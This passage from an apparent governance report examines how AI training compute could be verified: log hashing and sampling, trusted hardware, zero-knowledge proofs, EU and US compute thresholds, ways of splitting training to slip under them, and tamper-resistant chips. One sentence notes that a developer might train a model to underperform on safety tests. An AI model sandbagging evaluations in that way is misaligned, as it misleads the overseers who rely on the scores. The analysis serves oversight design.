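|---|---|
| Monthly total for the operator | Roughly how much computing the operator does |
| Total for one model | The approximate size of the model |
| Hourly readings from each chip | When training runs start, stop and fail, and when customers are busiest |
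| Records of which chips exchanged data | How the developer divides its chips between projects, and so its research priorities |
| Log of every kernel | The model's architecture and number formats |
| Training transcript | The data mix, the settings and the checkpoints |
| Full memory snapshots from all chips | The model itself, the data in use and users' prompts |

The order of the last two is debatable, since a transcript also contains the weights. But snapshots from chips that serve a model expose the model's customers as well as its developer.

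Even a single figure for total training compute can reveal roughly how large a model is. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token of data. If a rival guesses that the developer used 20 tokens per weight, the total is about 120 times the square of the number of weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, from which the rival would estimate 560 billion weights. The true figure is 405 billion, so the estimate is about 40% too high but still close enough to be useful to a competitor.

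A kernel log reveals much more because it can include matrix dimensions. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) found a harmless example while comparing published systems in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The paper on one system did not give the length of its test input, so they inferred it from the matrix dimensions.

### Publishing hashes and opening a few entries

An operator can publish hashes of its records without revealing the records. The hash chain in the periodic reports already allows this, but to check one old entry against the latest signed head, a verifier needs every later entry too. A Merkle tree removes that requirement. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator gives the verifier the entry and the neighbouring hashes along its path to the root. The verifier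 then recomputes the root and compares it with the published one.

Suppose 10,000 chips each log one entry an hour. In 30 days they produce 7.2 million entries, and each entry's path contains 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. If 1% of the entries are false, a verifier who opens 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, and the unopened entries stay private.

The verifier must choose the entries after the operator has published the root, or the operator could alter those entries beforehand. The choice should also be random to protect the operator, because a verifier free to choose could open every entry from the week before a product launch.

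A plain hash hides a log entry only if an outsider can't guess it. If an entry has only a million possible values, a rival can hash all of them and look for a match, so the operator has to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

Hashing takes almost no compute, and a correct opening proves that the operator has not changed the entry since publishing the root. But the entry could have been false from the start, so the verifier needs something to compare it with, such as a signed meter reading. A sample will also usually miss a single false entry, and it cannot establish an exact total.

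### Releasing the full log later

Petrie and Aarne suggest giving regulators the full logs after a delay, because some secrets lose their value with time. If training compute doubles every six months, as Ansari says, a leading run 18 months later would use eight times as much compute, and a description of the old run would be less useful to a rival.

Other log contents stay sensitive for longer. Customers' prompts remain private, and the developer may still be using the weights. The verifier also learns of a violation 18 months late. Storage is a smaller problem. At the rate given earlier for detailed logs, 10,000 chips would fill about 4.7 petabytes in that time.

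If operators released logs only after an incident, most logs would never leave the site. But someone has to decide what counts as an incident. A regulator deciding alone might open any log, while an operator with a veto could block every release. One compromise would be to encrypt the log and divide the key among five parties, so that any three could open it. The operator would also have to publish the log's root hash before any incident, or it could rewrite the log afterward.

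### Sending out only a yes or no

The guarantee processor beside each AI chip could check whether a rule was followed and export only the answer. Petrie and colleagues want its design to be open source, so that both sides can see what it would reveal. They also want its enclosure to erase the chip's secrets, including its signing key, if anyone tampers with it.

Short answers can still leak a lot when there are many of them. Suppose the verifier knows that a model's total compute lies between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP and can ask whether it is below any chosen number. Ten well-chosen questions would narrow the total to a range about half a percent wide. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on which limits to check and restrict the number of questions.

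They also have to agree on who controls the firmware. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require a firmware update regularly, for example every three months, and stop working without it. Whoever approves the updates could change which rule the processor checks or which data it exports. In their proposal, the approver could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

A total is easy to compare with a limit, but other rules are harder to reduce to a yes or no. For example, a processor could run a safety test on a model and release only the score, but the developer might have trained the model to underperform on such tests. Petrie and colleagues think it is very difficult to check for such training while keeping its details private.

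### Checking records on protected or shared hardware

Some checks require the sensitive records themselves. Rerunning part of a training transcript, for instance, requires checkpoints and data. The operator could encrypt these and send them to a confidential virtual machine, where a checking program that both sides have read would process them and release only a verdict. Launch-time attestation is useful here because the machine runs one fixed program.

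A trusted execution environment (TEE), the isolated zone that confidential computing relies on, protects data only while it is inside the hardware. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that if the program sends the data to another server, the data is no longer confidential, even though nobody has broken the encryption. Both sides therefore have to audit the program, and they also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

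Rival states may not trust a manufacturer, but they could guard the computers together. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre for privacy-preserving computations and special verification hardware in ordinary data centres. They believe this would let states verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years, given a serious effort.

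Such a cluster could be fairly small. In the earlier example, the verifier repeated 20 of a transcript's 1,000 segments. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, repeating them would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which 500 chips at the usual assumed speed would finish in 12 days. The 20 starting checkpoints would take up 240 terabytes at 12 terabytes each. The larger problem is the risk of theft, since a building that held the weights of several developers would be an obvious target.

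### When confidentiality shuts out the monitor

Confidential computing hides a workload from the machine's owner. A cloud company that rents out confidential GPUs therefore cannot inspect a customer's workload to tell a regulator whether the customer is training a model or serving one. The same isolation blocks monitoring software on the host computer. An electricity meter would still work, with the uncertainties described earlier.

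This may soon affect more of AI companies' work. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, in which only the code inside a protected machine can read a user's encrypted prompt. An outside auditor can compare the public source code with the hash in the machine's certificate and check public logs of which code ran on a given day. Those records identify the code, but they don't include the prompts or how much work the code did.

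A monitor that needs more information has to run inside the protected zone, as part of the attested software. Gloria Z suggests enforcing rules there by routing every request through access controls, safety filters and audit logging, so that nobody outside has to collect users' conversations. But attestation shows only that the software is unaltered, and unaltered software might still store all of users' data. Users therefore need someone to read the code, which developers may not want to publish if it contains their techniques.

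Protected hardware also doesn't guarantee that a provider is careful. Miller describes a test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to such providers, disconnected three of them, apparently including one that offers only private inference in protected hardware.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and FlashProve

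A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it. The proof relies on mathematics, so the verifier can check that the stated computation is correct without trusting a chipmaker.

Xia and colleagues explain how such proofs work for neural networks. The operator first commits to the weights, then writes the computation as a large set of equations over whole numbers. Most of these equations describe matrix multiplication, which consists of sums. A method called sumcheck can check a sum of 2^*n* terms in *n* short rounds, so a billion terms take about 30. In each round the verifier supplies a random number, and a cheating operator would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the operator proves that each input-output pair appears in a table agreed in advance.

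Anthropic released its promised prototype of provable inference, called FlashProve, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the purpose: a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from that model. It adds that such proofs could help to verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the results:

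| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 with 24 processor cores |
| Commitment to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
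| Overhead compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times per GPU, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

FlashProve is a large improvement over an earlier system, zkLLM. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM needed about 0.39 seconds per token for a model of 13 billion weights, while FlashProve needs about 0.009 seconds. However, FlashProve runs on a newer GPU, and the two tests are not directly comparable.

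Proving a reply takes 72 times as much compute as serving it, so nobody would prove every reply, but a verifier could check a sample. The operator would commit to a month of replies, and the verifier would then pick 300 for the operator to prove. If 1% of the month's replies came from a different model, the sample would probably include one, and the operator could not produce a valid proof for it. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU would take about 47 minutes to prove 300 replies of 1,024 tokens, and the verifier would take about 85 minutes to check the proofs.

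The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound and reveals nothing private. But as Pogorelec notes, the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and the team does not promise that the three match exactly. People still have to compare them by hand.

### Why this does not prove a training run

A FlashProve proof covers one reply from one finished model. It doesn't show how much computing went into the model or what else the chips did that month.

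The method is also hard to extend to training. FlashProve saves work by committing to the weights once, but training changes them at every step. Repeating a 39-minute commitment for each of 500,000 steps would take one machine 37 years, not counting the time to prove the calculations. A training proof would also have to cover the gradients and the weight updates. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the length of a training run and its use of randomness add to the difficulty.

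The closest results so far are for fine-tuning, where a developer adjusts an existing model. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step for models of 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes on one GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Their method trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed, so even this is an easy case. At a thousandfold overhead, the 58-day run would take about 159 years to prove on the same 50,000 chips. For full training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that the overhead is about 500,000 times.

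*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the finished model instead of checking the training process. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, regardless of how long training had lasted. Like other tests of finished models, this could help with a rule about what a model can do, but not with a rule about FLOP.

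Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the FLOP count itself, by sampling. The developer commits to a private description of the training procedure, and during the run its GPUs publish Merkle roots of their intermediate results. Taps record hashes of the traffic between servers. When the auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it and proves that randomly chosen numbers from it are correct. If 1% of the numbers in a result were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would miss the error about once in 10^20 attempts. Each proof also carries a running total:

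F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP in step t, with F(t) ≤ limit

They estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the GPUs' results exactly repeatable, and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. They list thirteen unsolved problems and think the riskiest is proving the gradient calculations at a useful scale. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick, which use only some of their weights for each token. The running total would also leave out any earlier run that produced the starting weights, so the developer would still have to prove that those weights were random.

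### Learning "below the limit" and nothing else

If the chips have trustworthy meters, the operator can prove the total amount of computation without proving the training computation itself. The proof has to take the meter readings as given, because they come from outside it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows, in a standard theoretical model, that zero-knowledge proofs cannot exist for all computations that depend on outside answers, such as meter readings or the result of a physical experiment. It also shows that this obstacle disappears if the outside source signs each answer, as a meter would by signing its readings.

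Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 24 days and uses 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit is 10^25. At the end, a guarantee processor signs a certificate with the hash of the model and the table of counts from the distributed method, one for each chip. The table takes up about 280 kilobytes. The check then has four steps:

1. The registry of chips publishes a Merkle root of all approved signing keys.
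2. The developer publishes a commitment to the model, made with a random number so that nobody can match it to a known hash.
3. The developer produces a proof that it holds a certificate for the committed model, that the signing key is on the registry, that the signature is valid, and that T(1) + T(2) + … + T(*n*) ≤ 10^25.
4. The verifier checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

The verifier would get the same answer if the total were 10^22 or 9.9 × 10^24. It would not see which chips took part or how the work was divided. To also hide the number of chips, the developer would have to pad the table with zeros to a fixed length, such as 100,000 rows. The proof would be far easier to make than FlashProve's, because checking a signature and adding up a table takes much less computation than generating one token. But nobody has built the certificates yet.

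The verifier still has to trust that the meters counted correctly, that no one has extracted a signing key, and that all the data passed through guarantee processors. If any of these assumptions were wrong, the proof would still pass. The verifier also has to trust the registry and the software that checks the proof. It needs separate evidence that the committed model is the one the developer deployed. A system like FlashProve might supply that evidence.

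A guarantee processor could add up the table itself and sign a statement that the total is below 10^25, with no need for a zero-knowledge proof. The proof is useful mainly when the total is computed on an ordinary computer that the verifier doesn't trust.

### Surveillance and limits on scope

The people who collect monitoring data can misuse it. An official with hourly readings could tell a favoured company that a competitor had begun a large training run. A government with memory snapshots from serving chips could search users' prompts for its critics. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Gloria Z counts the erosion of personal privacy among the worst ways AI governance could fail.

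Baker and colleagues' main answer is to limit verification to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips in use for several months. A university laboratory or a small company would have nothing to report. They also propose that both sides vet the network taps and sensors and restrict what these devices can do, and that several parties must approve any enforcement action.

Limits on what officials can see are stronger when the equipment enforces them. If a chip can export only a total and a hash, an official who wants users' prompts must first get new firmware approved, and other parties can refuse. A legal promise to ignore the prompts in a full snapshot offers less protection, since a later government could break it without changing any hardware.

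A limit based on scale works only if small clusters cannot do anything the rules forbid. To plan for the opposite case, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will let them do more with the same computing. Verification would then have to cover small data centres, including those that Baker and colleagues' limit would exempt.

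## Can a compute threshold be avoided by splitting up the training?

Splitting a model's training across many sites or stages does not reduce the total computation. Whether it gets a developer under a threshold depends on which pieces of work the law adds together and whether any record links them.

### What counts in the European Union

Article 51 of the EU AI Act still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in its official July 2026 version. According to Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the Act, the total counted toward the threshold includes compute used for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

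The detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that enforcement has included fines since 2 August 2026.

The general rule is to include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This covers fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on only the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 is included. Petrie and Aarne's distributed count could miss some of that compute, because a chip that sends nothing does not pass on its count.

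The guidelines leave out several other kinds of work. Developers need not count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because that data may look the same as any other public data. If they distill a model, they need not count the compute used to train the parent model. Failed experiments do not count if their only benefit was what the staff learned from them. A verifier may find it hard to distinguish a failed data-generation experiment, which does not count, from discarded samples, which do, because the chips do the same work in both cases.

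Calculations that the chips repeat to save memory do not count either. In the earlier example, a developer honestly declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the chips' certificate showed 1.2 × 10^25 because it included repeated calculations. The developer's figure is correct under the guidelines, so the verifier would have to subtract the repeated work from the meter reading. Number formats are simpler, since an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

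Developers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore estimate a true total of 1.04 × 10^25 as 8 × 10^24 in good faith.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that compute for a model already classed as a systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

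### California and New York

California's SB 53 (2025) covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A meter that counted only floating-point operations could therefore undercount the total. That total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Act does not mention synthetic data, distillation or failed runs.

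New York's RAISE Act will soon use almost the same definition (text published by the New York State Senate). The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 and give the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules. The regulator may be able to settle some of what the definition leaves open.

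The bill that New York's legislature first passed went further on distillation. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. The amendments removed that part, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| Work | EU guidelines | California and New York |
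|---|---|---|
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Public synthetic data | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training of a parent model in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | Not mentioned |
| Training behind inherited weights | Counts | Counts if the same developer trained them, otherwise unclear |

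### Splitting over time

Suppose a developer stops a training run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, saves the weights, and resumes a month later under a new project name for another 9 × 10^24. The EU guidelines treat this as one model with a total of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, because they count the large pre-training run and everything the same provider does to the model afterwards. Calling the second run a new model would not lower the total, because the compute used to train its starting weights also counts. California and New York likewise add the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run.

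The law has dealt with this kind of splitting fairly well, but two separate meter totals would not show that training had been split. Each training record therefore needs the hash of its starting weights and the total compute used to produce them. That total must also carry over between reporting periods, or a run that continued past the end of the year would appear to start again from zero.

The EU rules also require a developer to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. The run in the 58-day example would pass 10^25 on its sixth day, so a regulator relying on monthly meter reports would learn of it weeks later.

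It is less clear whether training after release counts toward the threshold. Recital 111 refers to work done before deployment, but the guidelines treat development after release as part of the same model's lifecycle.

### Splitting over places

Under each of the three laws, FLOP count the same regardless of which building or cloud company they come from. The EU guidelines also include development that someone else carries out on the provider's behalf, and if a consortium releases a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

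But often only the developer can see the whole run. At the usual assumed speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. If five cloud companies each supplied a fifth, each would bill for 1.4 million chip-hours, enough for only 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Ansari considers billing data the most readily available way to monitor computing, but notes that it covers one company at a time and leaves out the developer's own machines. Software that recognises training also becomes less accurate when the work is spread across providers.

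Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. To catch the run in the example, someone would have to combine the five companies' totals and know who owns each account, in case the accounts had different names. Even then, the combined total would measure a customer's compute rather than a single model's. The distributed count could link the compute to a model if every site had guarantee processors.

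SB 53 is harder to apply when separate firms split the training. It places its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. Suppose two firms each put 6 × 10^25 FLOP into one model. The model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP passes the threshold, but on a literal reading neither firm has used enough to be a frontier developer. The Act combines affiliates' revenue to determine which developers are large, but its text has no such rule for their computing. A rule-maker could close this gap by counting the combined computing of all the firms that worked on a model.

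### Splitting over lineage

A developer can build on another company's model by continuing to train its weights or by training a new model on its outputs.

Under the EU's one-third rule, a company can train existing weights further and bring the total compute above the threshold without becoming the responsible provider. If it adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a downloaded model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, but the addition is less than a third of the original. However, the one-third rule is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still hold the company responsible. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach a third, and the rule is mainly forward-looking.

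SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed threshold instead. It would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. For an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is close to the EU threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. For one trained with 10^27 FLOP, the EU threshold would be 3.3 × 10^26, about eleven times higher than the bill's. The Commission prefers a relative threshold because the same change, made with the same amount of data, takes more compute on a larger model.

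When a model is trained on a parent model's outputs, the EU guidelines exclude the parent's training compute from the new model's total, and the American laws do not mention it. New York's deleted provision avoided the counting problem by covering a distilled model because of its parent, regardless of the distilled model's own compute total.

### One model in four stages

The earlier four-stage example, which runs from base model B to the distilled model S, shows how much these choices matter. The sizes below are percentages of the threshold, so they apply equally to the EU's 10^25 and the American 10^26:

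| Work | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|
| Pretraining B | 60% |
| Continued pretraining, giving C | 25% |
| Reinforcement learning, giving R | 30% |
| R writes D, including discarded answers | 10% |
| Training S on D | 15% |
| A failed experiment | 10% |

Every item is below the threshold, and together they come to 150%. The totals for R and S depend on who is counting:

| Rule or record | Total for R | Total for S |
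|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, if D is private | 115% | 25% |
| EU guidelines, if D is public | 115% | 15% |
| California and New York | 115% | 15%, or 25% if writing D counts |
| Launch-time attestation | None | None |
| A separate meter total for each run | 30% | 15% |
| Snapshots with full transcripts | 115% | 15%, with the author of D unproved |
| Distributed count, if its tables travel with the weights and data | 115% | Up to 140% |
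| Linked certificates that state the computing in each stage | 115% | Whichever total the rule requires |

Under all three laws, R exceeds the threshold if one developer did all the work. Separate meter totals would not show this, since no single run exceeds 60% of the threshold. Adding up every meter in the fleet would give 150%, which includes the failed experiment.

S is well under the threshold in all three laws, but its distributed count could reach 140% because R's whole history could have influenced D. A certificate based on that count would wrongly report S as over the limit. The rule-maker could change the law to match the hardware, but then R's entire total would count toward any model trained on a few pages of R's output. Linked certificates avoid the problem by keeping the stages separate, so the verifier can include or leave out each one as the law requires.

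The answer for R changes if a second company downloads B and does the next two stages itself. The second company adds 55%, which is more than a third of B's 60%, so under the EU guidelines it becomes the provider of a model at 115%. On the literal reading of SB 53, neither company would be a frontier developer.

### Outside data: explain it or wait

All these totals can be too low if a developer brings in weights or data from unmetered hardware. Petrie and Aarne propose that, before a monitored cluster uses outside data, the developer must either explain where it came from or hold it back for a set time. A certificate with a table of counts would be one kind of explanation. For unexplained data, the wait limits how quickly a developer can build one undeclared stage on another.

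With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, they calculate that reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months. That equals ten runs times three months, but ten runs in a row have only nine waits between them, which total 27 months. The other three months must come from a wait before the first run or after the last, or from the training itself.

Training time would normally more than cover the difference. On 50,000 chips at the usual assumed speed, each run takes 58 days, so ten runs and nine waits would take about 46 months. To finish in under 30 months without an extra wait, a developer would have to complete each run in about nine days, which would require roughly 320,000 chips. Thirty months is therefore a reasonable estimate, though a developer with a very large fleet could finish slightly sooner.

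The delay would hold a developer well behind the general trend. If the computing used for leading models kept doubling every six months, it would grow 32-fold in 30 months, compared with tenfold under the rule.

The calculation assumes that the runs follow one another. If one run could use unexplained results from several others at once, the total would grow faster, so the rule would also have to limit how much unexplained material a run can use. The guarantee processor would need a reliable clock and a record of when each file arrived. The rule would also prevent honest developers from training on last week's news or customer feedback unless they could document its origin.

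### Distributed training, better algorithms and the case for thresholds

Ansari names distributed training and more efficient algorithms among the main threats to governance based on computing. They cause different problems.

Distributed training mostly weakens rules about facilities. The revoked US executive order's reporting rule for large clusters applied only if their network bandwidth also exceeded 100 gigabits per second. A group of sites with slower connections could do the same training without meeting that condition. A limit on cumulative compute would still apply, because splitting up the training doesn't change the model's total. But the verifier has to find all the sites, which is harder if scattered training is as efficient as Harack and colleagues assume.

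Better algorithms weaken the threshold even if every meter is accurate and nobody splits up the training. Suppose they halve the compute needed for a given level of capability each year. If a model takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train now, an equally capable one would take 2.5 × 10^24 in three years, a quarter of the European threshold.

Meanwhile, growing budgets push more models over the same threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The Commission had not committed to one, though it had put a review on its agenda, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review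 it regularly. At the six-month doubling rate, a tenfold increase would delay the problem by about 20 months. It would also miss more of the models that better algorithms have made trainable with little compute, so a single threshold cannot solve both problems.

Defenders of thresholds treat compute as a rough measure of danger. The Commission's guidelines call it "an imperfect proxy" but still the most suitable one for now. Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate before they start. In the EU, passing the threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest with evidence that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as how many people use the model, how autonomous it is and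 which tools it has access to.

California's SB 53 addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the Act's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting the Act into practice, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make. It adds that the Act has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

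The defence is convincing for rules that use compute to decide which models to examine more closely. If a developer splits its training and the total appears to be below the threshold, tests of the finished model may still show that it is among the most advanced, and the Commission can act on that. An agreement that limits training itself cannot rely on those tests, because they do not measure training compute.

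## Can the record be trusted when the operator holds the chips?

A limit on training therefore depends on records of the computation. In most of the proposals above, the operator's own chips sign those records. Each signature depends on a secret key and firmware inside hardware that the operator can open, alter or replace.

### Cheating in secret and cheating openly

Security researchers distinguish covert adversaries from overt ones. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to go unnoticed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* takes the term "covert adversary" from a 2010 paper by Aumann and Lindell and applies it to rival states under an AI agreement. Such a state would exploit any gap in the monitoring, but would comply where the other side would probably catch a false claim. An overt adversary doesn't mind being caught and will break the device openly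 if that frees the chips from monitoring.

Petrie and Aarne expect an AI company subject to domestic law to hide any cheating. Any employee might report it, so the company could involve only a few trusted people, although Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state that wants to appear to comply with a treaty would also hide its cheating, but it might assign hundreds of specialists to the task. A state that openly breaks the treaty would not need secrecy and could assign thousands.

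The number of chips an adversary has to break depends on its aim. Breaking one may be enough to steal a model. An operator would have to falsify the meters on nearly 10,000 chips to hide a 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP, at the per-chip speed in the 58-day example.

### Why a limit on future use needs stronger protection

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice that someone has attacked it. A tamper-respondent device reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys when someone opens the enclosure.

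Tamper evidence is enough to check a claim about the past. If an operator submits a 90-day record and an inspector finds broken seals on 500 of the chips, the verifier can reject those chips' readings and treat the broken seals themselves as a violation. A covert adversary who expects this has little reason to tamper with the chips.

Evidence of tampering is not enough to enforce a promise about future use. Suppose a state openly removes the part that stops its chips when their licences expire. The broken seals are plain to see, but the state doesn't care and keeps training on the chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the device to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can get around the limit.

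A device that disables itself when someone tampers with it needs sensors, such as a conductive mesh around the chip whose electrical properties change if it is cut. It also needs a battery, so that unplugging the server doesn't switch the sensors off. When the sensors detect an attack, the device could blow fuses throughout the chip or release a stored charge that destroys its circuits. The enclosure must also let out the chip's heat, which for a B200 GPU is up to 1,200 watts.

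Petrie and Aarne also describe a design that needs no battery, in which the chip derives its key from the physical properties of the intact enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those properties and destroys the key. The chip can then no longer sign reports, which protects a record well, but it can still compute. The designers could encrypt the chip's firmware with the same key so that the chip could not run without the key. But an operator who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware could use it on every chip.

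False alarms are also more expensive when the chip disables itself. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt a large cluster. If each chip averaged one false alarm a century, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose about 100 a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. With a tamper-evident seal, a false alarm would only require an investigation.

### What has to hold inside the chip

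A signed record is reliable only if several conditions hold together:

| Condition | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The chip runs only firmware signed by a party the verifier trusts | The operator installs firmware that undercounts |
| The chip refuses older versions | The operator reinstalls a version with a known flaw |
| The private key stays inside the chip | Anyone with a copy can sign false reports |
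| The chip's design is sound | One flaw exposes every chip of that model |
| The manufacturer is honest | Chips leave the factory with a false meter or a back door |

The version ratchets described earlier address the second condition. The first condition depends on who controls the signing key, which is normally the manufacturer. If the verifier doesn't trust the manufacturer, Baker and colleagues suggest revoking its key and giving someone else the authority to approve firmware.

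Nothing checks the code that starts secure boot, so malicious code there could conceal itself. Baker and colleagues think inspectors may have to use a microscope to examine the memory that stores that code.

Baker and colleagues doubt current chips partly because of the commercial pressures on chip companies. Security can slow a chip or delay its release, and the experts they interviewed said that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. NVIDIA shipped about 4 million GPUs to data centres in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

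Researchers with physical access have broken confidential-computing hardware already in use. Intel and AMD replied, in *TEE.fail* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) respectively, that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. AMD has nevertheless released fixes for another flaw that requires physical access to exploit, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. In November 2026 it announced processors designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These processors belong to its Versal AI Edge series and are not the large accelerators that developers use to train frontier models.

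### What a stolen key does to a 90-day record

If an operator extracts a chip's private key on day 75 of a 90-day record, they can then sign any meter reading in the chip's name and re-sign an altered log.

How much of the record the operator can rewrite depends on what the verifier already has. If the whole record arrives on day 90, the operator can rewrite all of it. If the verifier has received a log head every day, the first 75 days are fixed and the operator can falsify only the last 15.

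But the verifier doesn't know the theft happened on day 75. If it discovers the theft on day 90 and last inspected the chip on day 30, the operator might have had the key for 60 days. Reports that arrived on time during those days could be false too. At its 16-bit peak, one chip could have done 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. If the operator stole the keys of 100 chips, up to 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP would be in doubt. A design flaw that exposed the keys of all 10,000 chips would put up to 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP in doubt, five times the European threshold.

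An operator with one chip's key could do more damage under the distributed count, because a single chip signs the certificate for a finished model. They could forge a certificate that left out most of the chips. To catch this, the verifier would have to compare the certificate with the other chips' reports and establish what those chips had been doing.

Theft of the manufacturer's keys would be even more dangerous. A thief with the firmware key could falsify meter readings as well as bypass licences, and a thief with the key that certifies chips could create valid identities for chips that don't exist.

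Replacing a chip's signing key regularly limits how much of the past record an operator can forge after stealing a key. For example, a chip could generate a new signing key every 30 days, send the verifier the matching public key, and erase the old private key. An operator who broke into the chip on day 75 would find only the third key and could not re-sign records from the first 60 days. Each key has to come from fresh random numbers, because an operator who stole the chip's permanent secret could recreate any key derived from it. NVIDIA's current attestation key has this weakness.

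Once a key is revoked, verifiers should stop accepting it. Revocation protects later reports but cannot restore trust in earlier ones, and the verifier still has to decide when the doubtful period began. Frequent inspections shorten that period.

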